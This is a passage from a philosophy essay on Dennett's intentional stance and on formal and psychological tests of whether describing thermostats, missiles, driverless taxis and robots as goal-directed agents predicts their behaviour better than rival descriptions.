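Dennett supports the first premise with a list of things on which the strategy works at least a little, including people, dogs, fish, clams and chess computers. The last is lightning, which an electrician told him sometimes gets "tricked" into taking a second-best path to the ground. He thought that sorting the real believers from the rest would be "a Sisyphean labor" unless someone drew a line by decree. But things can differ without a sharp line between them. For example, day differs from night even though no exact moment separates them. Still, the first premise gives realists some reason to say what more a real belief requires.

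The second premise answers the worry that whether something has beliefs would depend on the observer. A homeowner might find it handy to say that her thermostat wants the room warmer, while an engineer can predict it without such talk. It would be absurd if the thermostat were a believer for one of them and not for the other. Dennett replies that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but their choice doesn't affect how well it would work. He maintains this even for imaginary Martians who could predict people's behavior from physics alone.

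But Dennett says there is sometimes no objective fact about exactly which beliefs a person has. This can happen when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, because no interpretation may predict them well, or two may do so equally well. For example, the taxi's ten-second wait might be interpreted as a sign that it believes the tree could move, or that it wants to give the passenger time to object to a detour. If no possible behaviour favoured either interpretation, the strong claim implies that neither would be right.

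John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, thought such ties would be rare. In a letter to Dennett, he compared the problem to breaking a code (McCarthy 1986). A very short coded message might have two sensible solutions, but a longer one almost never does, and he expected reasonably elaborate robots to have only one interpretation. The taxi's wait is like a very short message, so more observations would help. If the taxi also waits ten seconds with no passenger on board, it probably isn't giving anyone time to object.

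### What a thermostat believes

The third premise is meant to answer the charge that the strong claim attributes belief too readily. Dennett begins with a household thermostat, the simplest case that he thinks can hold our attention. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so it is too generous to say that it believes the room is too cold and the boiler is off, and wants the room warmer. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different devices. At most, the thermostat believes that something is too low and that it should switch something on, and this belief is about a particular boiler only because the thermostat is attached to that boiler.

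Dennett then improves the thermostat step by step. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He lets it choose the fuel, find the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes its internals more complicated and gives each belief-like state more possible causes and effects. Each also leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do, so that nobody could use the improved thermostat to control a train, for example. In the end it would work in practically only one kind of environment, and then, according to Dennett, we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

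Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat becomes something that really represents the world. A person differs from a thermostat only in degree, but the difference is so great that understanding the thermostat does very little to explain how a person works inside.

On this scale, the cruise missile is well above the thermostat but below the taxi. Its terrain-matching program might work about as well in a submarine that measured the depth of the seabed, so its inner states are about hills largely because its radar points at hills. The taxi's software distinguishes cyclists from pedestrians and predicts what each will do, and it is hard to think of anything it could control except a vehicle on a road. But it would also work in a good simulation of a road. That may not count against it, since Dennett allows that a person moved to an exact replica of the Earth wouldn't notice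 the change.

So the strong claim doesn't make belief quite as easy to have as it first appears. But a realist can accept the third premise and draw the opposite conclusion. If prediction works only because the taxi has suitable inner states, perhaps those states are the beliefs, and successful prediction is just evidence that they exist.

The fourth premise is meant to rule this out. Dennett says that we first discover that the strategy works on something and only then try to interpret its inner states as representations. He asserts more than he argues that only their role in regulating behaviour could make them representations. He thinks it is beyond doubt that people's behaviour has a real pattern that we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. He treats it as a separate claim that the brain contains a second pattern that roughly matches the first, with a distinct state for each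 belief. He expected some version of this second claim to prove true but didn't think it was obvious. The two sides disagree mainly about what would follow if it were false. On Dennett's view people would still have beliefs, whereas a realist who identifies beliefs with such states would have to conclude that people have none.

### McCarthy's separate ascriptions

McCarthy was also willing to say that thermostats have beliefs, but he used a different standard. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful if it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. An ascription can therefore be legitimate without being very useful, and he thought this was true of the thermostat.

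He ascribes to the thermostat one goal, that the room should be OK, and just three possible beliefs. If it is set to 20 degrees, it believes that the room is too cold when the temperature is below 19, too hot when it is above 21, and OK in between. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

To make this more precise, he wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) for the statement that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. He doubted that anyone could give a single definition of *B* for all machines, so he proposed criteria for judging a whole scheme of ascriptions. The beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another, be as consistent as possible, and change sensibly as new information comes in. As far as possible, the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The scheme should also be economical, so if *B*₁ ascribes only some of the beliefs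 that *B*₂ does but accounts for the same behaviour and changes of state, *B*₁ is better. A stone that never changes or does anything gets no beliefs, because none are needed.

Complexity is not among McCarthy's criteria. In a 1979 footnote, he remarks that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. A driverless taxi has even more parts than those cars, but the relevant difference under his criteria is that we can explain its steering by ascribing to it a destination and beliefs about the road.

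He also explains why someone with a machine's complete program would still want to talk about its beliefs. She usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly. She can also often find a fault faster by asking what the machine wrongly believes. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat believed that it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat believed that the water was too cold. Both guesses were wrong, but they helped him decide what to check. A stuck valve had kept the downstairs controller from shutting off the hot water.

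If someone cuts the wires between a thermostat and the furnace, McCarthy would still say the thermostat knows that the room is too cold, since this may help whoever has to fix it. Here he seems to depart from the strong claim. The thermostat "wants" the room warmer and "knows" that it is cold, but the heating stays off, so ascribing these states to it no longer helps us predict the room's temperature. Dennett could reply that the belief still belongs to the best interpretation of the system as it normally works, but then the criterion is no longer just how well we can predict this thermostat now.

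In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, written before *True Believers* appeared in print, McCarthy (1979) objected that Dennett's account required too complete a set of mental states. He was not convinced that anything with beliefs must also have goals, and guessed that "much more partial intentional structures are reasonable". Suppose a roadside camera detects the fallen tree and reports it to the city's traffic office. We might say the camera believes that the street is blocked without supposing that it wants anything. Dennett's recipe does not cover this case, because it derives behaviour from beliefs and desires together.

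If we ascribe mental qualities one at a time, we can grant that the taxi knows where the tree is and still deny that it wants to get anywhere. On the definition of agency used here, such a car would not be an agent. McCarthy (1983) had a practical reason for treating the qualities separately. If we define "mind" by most of the qualities of the human mind and ask whether present machines have one, the answer is no, and we learn nothing more about them.

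In the note on Dennett, McCarthy also blurs the boundaries between the stances. He suggests that the intentional stance may be a special case of the design stance, since a system has to be organised in this way to reach its goals with the information and computing power it has. We also don't always need physics to predict how a malfunctioning system will behave. Someone who notices that an alarm clock runs slow can predict when it will ring without opening it. Some years later, in notes on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*, McCarthy (1990) objected to the words "all there is". "Usually we want more than predictability", he wrote, since someone could predict the paths of the planets perfectly and still not know that energy is conserved.

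### Why the criterion attracts people

Unlike some of its rivals, predictive power can be tested. Dennett gives the example of astrology. If birth dates predicted some people's fortunes, we could call those people "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are none. The intentional strategy predicts much better. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He didn't need a theory of their brains to predict this. He only had to assume that they could work out the answer and wanted to get it right.

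The criterion also applies equally to humans, animals and machines. Dennett imagines explorers on a distant planet who find creatures unlike anything on Earth. If natural selection has shaped the creatures, the explorers can work out what they need, what threatens them and what information would help them. The explorers can then begin to predict what the creatures will do, without assuming that they have human feelings or even that they eat or sleep. A criterion that required a brain or a language might exclude the creatures before anyone had observed their behaviour. Someone who thinks agency depends on inner causes will object that similar behaviour should be treated alike only when it has the same kind of cause.

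Finally, the criterion can be applied without a theory of consciousness. As Dennett says, it is much easier to decide whether a machine can be an intentional system than whether it can really think, be conscious or be morally responsible. The cyclist behind the taxi has to predict what it will do before those harder questions are settled. But this supports the modest claim better than the strong one, because the easier question may not be the one people were asking.

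Testing is also less simple than the bet on the mathematicians suggests. Dennett observes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise our view of what they knew or wanted, and only later doubt that they are rational. The cyclist can do the same if the taxi stays in front of the tree all afternoon. She can say that it didn't notice the side street, or that it wants to wait until the tree is cleared. If she can keep making such revisions, she can make any behaviour look rational without having predicted anything. For a fair test, she has to say what the taxi knows and wants before it reaches the tree, and the physicist and the engineer have to commit themselves beforehand too.

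## Testing whether an agent description predicts better

Suppose the cyclist, the engineer and the physicist all make their predictions before the taxi reaches the fallen tree. The engineer's prediction is more detailed than the cyclist's, but she needed the software to make it. A fair scoring method should consider both how detailed a prediction is and what was needed to make it.

Probability offers such a scheme. Before each move, every observer states how probable she thinks each possible move is. Her score is the product of the probabilities she gave to the moves the car actually made over the whole trip, which statisticians call the likelihood. An observer who gave 0.9 to each of ten moves that then happened scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If she gave only 0.01 to one of the ten, her score drops to about 0.004. With three possible moves each time, an observer who hedges by always giving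 each of them a third scores only 0.000017 over ten moves.

### Bayes' rule for agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used likelihoods to decide whether an observer should treat a system as an agent or as what they call a device. They describe a device by listing how it responds to its inputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. If the observer starts out thinking that the two are equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

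P(agent | behaviour) = L(agent) / (L(agent) + L(device)),

where L is the likelihood of the observed behaviour under each description. If the agent description made the behaviour four times as probable as the device description did, the probability of "agent" is 4/5.

The observer usually doesn't know which goal the system has, so L(agent) is an average over all the goals she considered possible, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. With 1,000 equally plausible goals, the one that turns out to fit has a weight of only one thousandth. This partly solves the problem of the cyclist who keeps inventing new wishes for a taxi that won't move. She can consider as many wishes as she likes, but their starting probabilities must add up to one, so each extra wish reduces the weight of the others.

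Orseau and colleagues first try the idea informally on three examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. For a thermostat, "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple, so neither description has much of an advantage. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead, reacting only to the current board. But "it wants to win at Go" is still a far shorter description than a mechanical one, which would consist mostly of an enormous list of numbers.

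### A missile at twelve forks

The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. An observer on the ground tracks a missile past 12 forks. At each fork, it can take one of three headings. Eleven of its 12 choices are the ones it would make if it were flying to a particular fuel depot. She compares three models:

- **Agent.** The missile is trying to reach one of 1,000 equally plausible targets. At each fork, it takes the heading that fits its target with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The likelihood is 0.9¹¹ × 0.05 / 1,000, or about 1.6 in 100,000.
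- **Pure chance.** Each heading has probability 1/3. The likelihood is (1/3)¹², or about 1.9 in a million.
- **Exact program.** The missile is running one of 2²⁰ (about a million) equally plausible guidance programs. The right program predicts each heading with probability 0.99, including the one that doesn't fit the depot. The likelihood is 0.99¹² / 2²⁰, or about 0.8 in a million.

If the observer thought the three models equally probable at the start, she should now give about 85% to the agent model, 10% to chance and 5% to the program model. These figures count only the target and the program that fit best. With a million programs and only 531,441 possible routes, about two wrong programs would probably match the whole route by luck, but the agent model stays ahead when they are included.

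She keeps watching, and the missile's choices continue to fit the depot as its target at 11 out of every 12 forks. The table gives the likelihoods in millionths.

| Forks passed | Choices that fit the depot | Agent | Pure chance | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 16 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 24 | 22 | 0.25 | 0.0000035 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 55 | 0.00000095 | practically 0 | 0.52 |

The program model leads by a factor of three by the 24th fork and about 550,000 by the 60th. The observer's uncertainty about which of the million programs is running lowers the program model's score only once, while the agent model's score falls at every misfit, because it gave that heading a probability of only 0.05. A detailed model that is right will usually overtake a rough one eventually if the data keep coming.

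Ascribing a second goal to the missile can improve the agent model. Suppose four of the five misfits were detours around a radar station, and the observer had allowed from the start that the missile might also want to avoid one of 100 possible stations. Now 59 choices fit, and the likelihood is 0.9⁵⁹ × 0.05 / (1,000 × 100), or about one in a billion. This reduces the program model's lead to a factor of about 520, a large improvement even though the observer has to divide her probability among 100 stations.

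An observer's starting knowledge matters just as much. An engineer who has the program doesn't have to divide by a million, so her likelihood after 12 forks is 0.89. The agent model gives only 0.016, even for an observer who knows the target in advance. The engineer should therefore stop using the agent model after a few forks, but the observer on the ground is right to use it.

Whether the agent description of this missile predicts better depends on which rivals the observer considers and how much data she has. It beats chance at every run length, beats the program model over 12 forks and loses to it over 60. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that winning the comparison makes the missile an agent, since the missile would have to stop being one somewhere around the 21st fork. Dennett's strong claim requires only that the intentional strategy predict reliably. Here it is right 55 times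 out of 60, the same proportion as over 12, and it loses the longer comparison only because the program model has improved.

### Circles, walls and balloons

Orseau and colleagues ran their comparison on a triangle moving around a simple computer maze with four coloured balloons. In their agent descriptions, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. Their device descriptions are tables that give the triangle's next move based on its last move and what is in the square ahead. There are more than 10¹⁴ such tables. The odds below follow from the likelihoods that Orseau and colleagues report.

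| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon gives stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so the triangle was unlikely to get there without aiming for it. The random walk shows a weakness of having only two categories, because it has to be put in one of them even though neither description predicts it well.

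In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. When the agent model assumed one fixed goal, the triangle's path favoured the device description by about a trillion to one. When the model allowed the triangle to change its goal occasionally, the same path favoured the agent description by an even larger margin. An observer who concludes that something isn't an agent may therefore only have tried too simple a model of its goals.

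The device descriptions are hard to choose. If they include every possible computer program, with shorter programs given a higher starting probability, some of those programs will work out the best way to reach a goal. Any agent description would then reappear among the devices, with its starting probability reduced only by a fixed factor. Programs could instead be penalised for the time they take to run, but if the agent description isn't also penalised for its planning time, it has an unfair advantage and everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving goals lower starting probabilities. That may work, but someone who adjusts the starting probabilities until the answers look sensible is already using some other idea of what an agent is.

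They also leave out the design stance, which is probably the most serious rival to an agent description of the missile and the taxi. People who work on a Tomahawk know roughly what each part is supposed to do, so they don't have to choose between its goals and the physics of its circuits. The program model in the fork example crudely approximates that knowledge, and it did well.

### Measuring a goal against chance

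In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does, without comparing it to a mechanical description. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time.

An observer who guesses at random gives each move a probability of 0.5, and the natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but is only fairly good at getting it can give 0.8 to the move towards the cheese. Her average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference:

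−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The observer doesn't have to know the mouse's skill beforehand. For each possible level of success, the method constructs the most random behaviour that would achieve it, then uses the level that best predicts what the mouse does. The description therefore assumes only that the mouse has a goal and some degree of competence.

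A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure tests only whether its success or failure could be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could put a minus sign in front of a score like this.

In the fork example, if the depot is taken as the missile's known goal, the missile would score about 9.0 out of 13.2 after 12 forks and about 45 out of 66 after 60. The score rises as evidence against chance builds up, while over the same 48 extra forks the agent model falls far behind the exact program. The two methods don't contradict each other, but reporting only the score could suggest that the case for agency was getting stronger. A clockwork mouse with a smell sensor wired to its wheels would also score the same as a live mouse that behaved identically.

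The paper's small computer experiments used a grid of four rows and ten columns, in which a simulated agent had to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. As the researchers made more of the agent's moves random, its score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 towards zero. When they made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four, the score of an agent that played perfectly fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. An easy goal generally provides less evidence because many routes would reach it by accident. For the same reason, an observer learns less about a missile's goal if it lands somewhere in a large country than if it hits a particular building.

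When the computer searched for the goal that best predicted the player's behavior, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, however wide the official goal was. The perfect player always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares. Measuring a machine only against the goal its makers announce can therefore miss a narrower goal that predicts its behavior better.

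Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise several problems for the measure in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. One involves a mouse in a grid without any cheese. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so its score for cheese is zero, and they complain that zero is then also the highest possible score. The complaint seems a little unfair, because a zero here just means that the observer has no evidence. But the example raises the same problem as the torpedo that searches an empty sea, since the mouse scores zero however methodically it looks for cheese.

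They also ask how specifically one should describe a goal. The mouse might want any cheese or only this piece, and it might want to eat it now or be content to claim it and eat it later. The missile's target could be the depot, the depot's roof, or a set of coordinates that the depot happens to occupy. To tell these targets apart, one would have to move the depot or change the stored image, and watching more ordinary flights wouldn't help.

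Other agents create a different problem. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated this reasoning. A self-driving car faces the same problem whenever it and another driver are each waiting at a junction to see what the other does. Methods exist for such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

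They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that the score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. The second claim seems right, but it doesn't quite support the first. Two people who agree on the models, the starting probabilities and the data will get the same score, whatever result they want. They may still disagree about which models to use, which the score can't settle.

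### Changing what the actions do

A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly will stop the water as well as any valve. Watching it won't reveal that the fit is an accident, because the rock does exactly what something that wanted to stop the water would do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such accidents from agency by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

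They illustrate this with a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The numbers swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should start trying to go left. It has to have some way of finding out about the change, for example through repeated trials. If it switches, the experimenter has evidence that it was going right because of where that took it.

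One could do the same to a missile by reversing the connections between its computer and its fins, so that a command to turn left turns it right. If the computer applies a fixed rule, it will make every error bigger, and the missile will spiral off. A human pilot with reversed controls might do no better on the first flight. If he survived, he would probably learn to cope, so on this definition he is an agent and the missile isn't.

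Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about thermostats. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same about most systems trained by reward and penalty. Training would have produced different behaviour in a different world, but the finished software no longer adapts.

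Waymo's cars seem to belong in the same category, since the learning is over before the software reaches the road. But it's not entirely clear what counts as adapting. Suppose a car brakes earlier on ice because it measures how well its tyres grip. It has changed its behaviour because its actions now have different effects. One could call this a change of policy, or say that the car is following the same policy with one more input. MacDermott and colleagues similarly object that the test depends on a distinction between ordinary variables and the "mechanisms" that govern them, which nobody has defined, and that the same system can pass or fail depending on how one draws the diagram.

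The method is also meant to count the agents in a system. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a common kind of learning system with two parts, a critic that forecasts the reward for each possible action and an actor that uses those forecasts to choose actions. In a detailed diagram, they find two agents: the critic, which aims to forecast accurately, and the actor, which aims to do what the critic rates highly. In a coarser but equally accurate diagram of the same system, they find one agent that pursues the reward. This may be the best available answer to the puzzle about the taxi whose checking layer blocks a manoeuvre that another part of the software proposed. The number of agents on board could depend on how much detail one needs.

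Unlike the Bayesian test, this one considers what a system would do as well as what it does. It also works when a system has very few possible moves, where the description of its behaviour is already so short that a goal can hardly shorten it. But someone has to carry out the change, which a pedestrian can't do to a passing car, or know enough about the machine to say what would happen.

### Reading beliefs in a machine's states

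Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check for consistency instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. The decision-maker can't observe the true state of the world, only signals from it. She keeps a probability for each possible state, updates them by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the best expected reward over time.

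Biehl and Virgo assume they know a machine's inner workings and look for a dictionary that translates each inner state into a set of probabilities about the world. For the dictionary to work, whenever the machine receives a signal, its next state must translate into exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. In every state, the machine's output must also be the best action for someone with those probabilities and a given goal.

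For example, suppose that a missile's computer keeps a number in its memory, and that we translate 5 as "50% sure of being over the western valley", 6 as 60%, and so on. The number is 5, and then the radar returns a reading that is four times as probable over the western valley as over the eastern one. By Bayes' rule, the probability should rise to

(0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8,

so the number should change to 8. If it changes to 6, the translation fails. If it changes to 8, the missile must also steer in whichever direction is best for a missile that is 80% sure it is over the western valley.

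The beliefs have to be consistent, but they don't have to be true. A missile with an outdated map could pass, because the check compares its states with one another, not with the actual terrain. That fits the ordinary idea that agents can be wrong, but it also leads to some odd results. The hidden states and rewards need to exist only in the interpretation, and even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the world.

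In another way, the standard is too strict. It requires exact updating and the best possible action, but real navigation software relies on many approximations, and people would fail too. Biehl and Virgo don't claim that all agents meet these conditions. They chose them because they make a precise definition possible. The method also loses one advantage of predictive power, because an observer has to look inside the machine before she can apply it.

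*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) goes back to outward behaviour. The observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and looks for an imagined environment in which the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. Success is marked by a signal that the system can't see. The imagined environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants.

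The two are hard to separate. Suppose a robot has to get a message to its base at least once, and it can't tell whether a message has arrived. It first tries the radio, which works with probability 0.9, and can then use the radio again or fire a flare. If the radio works, the base already has the message and a second one adds nothing. So the robot should fire the flare, although the radio is probably fine. It behaves just as if it had concluded that the radio was broken, so someone who inferred its beliefs from the flare alone would get them wrong. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that, in their framework, one can always treat a system like this as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule while also assuming, at each step, that it hasn't succeeded yet.

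They also prove that every system has some reading of this kind, even if it is only the trivial one that its goal is to do exactly what it does. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say that this casts doubt on Orseau and colleagues' attempt to tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour. It certainly shows that having a consistent reading isn't enough to make a system an agent. But the Bayesian comparison partly avoids this problem. "Take exactly these 12 headings" fits the missile's route perfectly, but there are 531,441 goals of that form. If the observer considers them equally plausible, the one that fits scores 1 in 531,441, the same as pure chance. It would score better only if she had found that goal more plausible than its rivals beforehand. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework can't yet determine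 which of the permitted readings is more useful.

### What people make of cars and robots

All these methods test how well an agent description would predict if somebody used it properly. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people use one at all instead. People can ascribe goals to a machine and still predict it badly, or predict it well while thinking of it as a mechanism. For example, a bus passenger can predict that the doors will close after the beep without supposing that the bus wants to leave.

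People adopt the stance on very little evidence, as Heider and Simmel found with their animated shapes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews such research and reports an explanation proposed by the psychologist Justin Barrett. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator may be fatal, so evolution could have favoured people who see agents too often. If that is right, the ease with which people see a goal in a machine is poor evidence that the machine has one. It doesn't even show that assuming a goal helps them predict the machine, since the habit could aid survival overall despite many false alarms.

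The observer's background matters too. In a study that Freire and colleagues describe, Spatola and colleagues showed people examples of humans interacting with robots and asked how plausible they found various interpretations of the scene. Among East Asian participants, a stronger inclination to believe in spirits in nature and objects was associated with attributing thought to the robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants, it was associated with attributing emotion, but not thought. Since the scenes don't change with the viewer's beliefs, at least some of what people ascribe to robots must come from the people themselves.

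Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018) ran a similar study on cars. They showed participants pictures of cars in traffic, some with a driver and some without, along with short descriptions of what each car was doing. Participants rated how intentional the behaviour was and how plausible they found different explanations of it. On the whole, they judged the driverless cars much as they judged the others, and they distinguished intentional from unintentional behaviour in both. But they agreed with one another considerably less about the driverless cars.

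That disagreement may matter more for prediction than the overall similarity does. If one pedestrian thinks a car is slowing down to let her cross and another thinks it is about to park, they will expect different things, and at least one of them will be wrong. The study can't show who would have been right, because the descriptions told participants what the car was doing and they only had to explain it.

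Marchesi and colleagues (2019) gave participants a questionnaire with 35 scenarios, each a short series of photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub doing something. For each scenario, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation and one that mentioned what the robot wants or thinks. The answers leaned somewhat towards the mechanical side, but participants also chose a substantial number of mental explanations, so people don't seem to have one fixed attitude to a robot. The slider records which explanation they prefer after the event. Someone could prefer the mechanical explanation for every scenario because she knows that robots are machines, and still rely on the robot's apparent goal to guess its next move.

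A person who is willing to ascribe beliefs to a robot still has to ascribe the right ones. Thellman and Ziemke have argued that this is unusually hard because most people don't know what a robot can perceive. We can usually work out what another human knows from where he is looking. A car's sensors may cover every direction at once, and lidar supplies its own light, so the car might detect a pedestrian on a dark road whom a human driver would miss. But it may also miss something any driver would notice, such as the closed construction zone. A pedestrian who applies Dennett's basic rule to a car will tend to ascribe to it the beliefs a human driver ought to have in its position, and she will be wrong in both cases.

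His recipe also requires her to assume that the car will act rationally on its beliefs. Datteri (2026) asks whether people really make that assumption about robots. They can use words like "wants" without making it. A parent who says that a toddler wants to put a cup on the table may still hold out a hand to catch it. Someone who talks about a robot this way ascribes a goal to it but expects it to fail, and she bases that prediction on what she knows about clumsy things.

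To find out whether the stance helps people predict, an experimenter would have to stop the film before the car acts. She could tell one group what the car is trying to do and what it has detected, give a second group a few rules about how its software responds, and tell a third group nothing. Everyone would then estimate the probability that the car would stop, swerve or drive on. Comparing these estimates with what the car did would show which group predicted best, regardless of whether its members thought cars have intentions.

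## Objections to predictive power, and the replies

Suppose the experiment with the stopped film favours the agency stance, because the people who know what the car is trying to do predict it best. That would support Dennett's modest claim, that predictive success justifies using the stance, but it wouldn't establish his strong claim, that anything the stance reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires. Most of the well-known objections target the strong claim, though some also limit the modest one.

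### The lectern that wants to stay where it is

Dennett raised this objection himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking:

1. Anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts has beliefs and desires.
2. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we will predict that it stays put, and we will always be right.
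3. So the lectern has beliefs and desires.

The conclusion is absurd, so something must be wrong with the first premise. Dennett replies that the stance gives us no predictive power over the lectern that we didn't already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

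Dennett's reply excludes the lectern by referring to what "we" already know, which raises the question of who "we" are. The taxi passes his test at least for the cyclist behind it, who had no other way to predict that it would turn right at the fallen tree. A homing missile passes for the pilot it is chasing, since he can predict that it will turn when he does. But it may fail for the engineer who designed it, because she can predict the same turn from its circuit diagram.

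In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter condition that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Under this "unity condition", we may explain a class of a system's behaviour by a goal only if the goal accounts for all the behaviour in that class and no single mechanical explanation does.

We can say that a thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees. But we can cover exactly the same cases without mentioning a goal, by saying that its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. Bennett concludes that the goal account is false, although he thinks philosophers can learn something from considering it.

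A hungry animal, by contrast, may run, climb, dig, swim or keep still, in response to a smell, a sound or a glimpse of movement. In each episode the animal had evidence that some movement would get it food, and it made that movement, but no single stimulus or movement is common to them all. Physiology could explain each episode separately, and more deeply, but the mechanism for digging up a root might have more in common with the one for digging a den than with the one for leaping at a rabbit. Only the goal groups the food-seeking episodes together, and it lets us predict that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow".

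Bennett considers an explanation to be a single mechanical one if its inputs are all of one sensory kind and its outputs are all of one motor kind, apart from a few adjustable quantities. His example is a chameleon catching a fly. He expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" if they learn that the fly's position simply sets the direction of the tongue.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) defends the condition by elimination. Chemical explanations go deeper than explanations by belief and desire and can be more precise, so he considers four answers to why we shouldn't always prefer them. The first is that chemistry can't explain some movements, which he says nobody believes today. The second is that we often don't know the chemistry, but he thinks this would be a poor defence of belief and desire if it were the best we had. The third is that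 we need no justification for explaining things by belief and desire, but then thermostats would easily qualify as having them. He prefers the fourth, that explaining behaviour by goals reveals a unity in it that chemistry would miss.

A simple heat-seeking missile turns towards the hottest spot in its view, more sharply the further the spot is from the centre. One rule, linking the angle of the spot to the angle of the fins, covers every turn it makes, so the missile fails Bennett's condition. The rule also predicts better when the pilot of the target aircraft drops a flare that burns hotter than his engine. It implies that the missile will follow the flare, while someone who thought that the missile wanted to hit the aircraft would expect it to stay on the aircraft.

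The cruise missile is harder to place. Accelerations, satellite signals, radar heights and camera images have nothing sensory in common, but they are all evidence of where the missile is. The missile responds to all of them by moving its fins, but Bennett allows variety in the inputs alone to be enough. He also treats the matter as one of degree, and describes goal-talk in some intermediate cases as "permissible but not very good", which seems about right for this missile.

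The taxi does better because it detects obstacles in several ways and may brake, wait, steer round them or take another street. One objection is that a single computer program controls all of this. But "the computer runs its program" is true of everything else the computer does too, so it doesn't pick out the occasions when the car avoids an obstacle. The objection is stronger if one learned model turns sensor readings directly into a path, since a critic could call that a single mechanism. Such a model has far more than a few adjustable quantities, so the taxi probably still passes, but this depends partly on how we count mechanisms.

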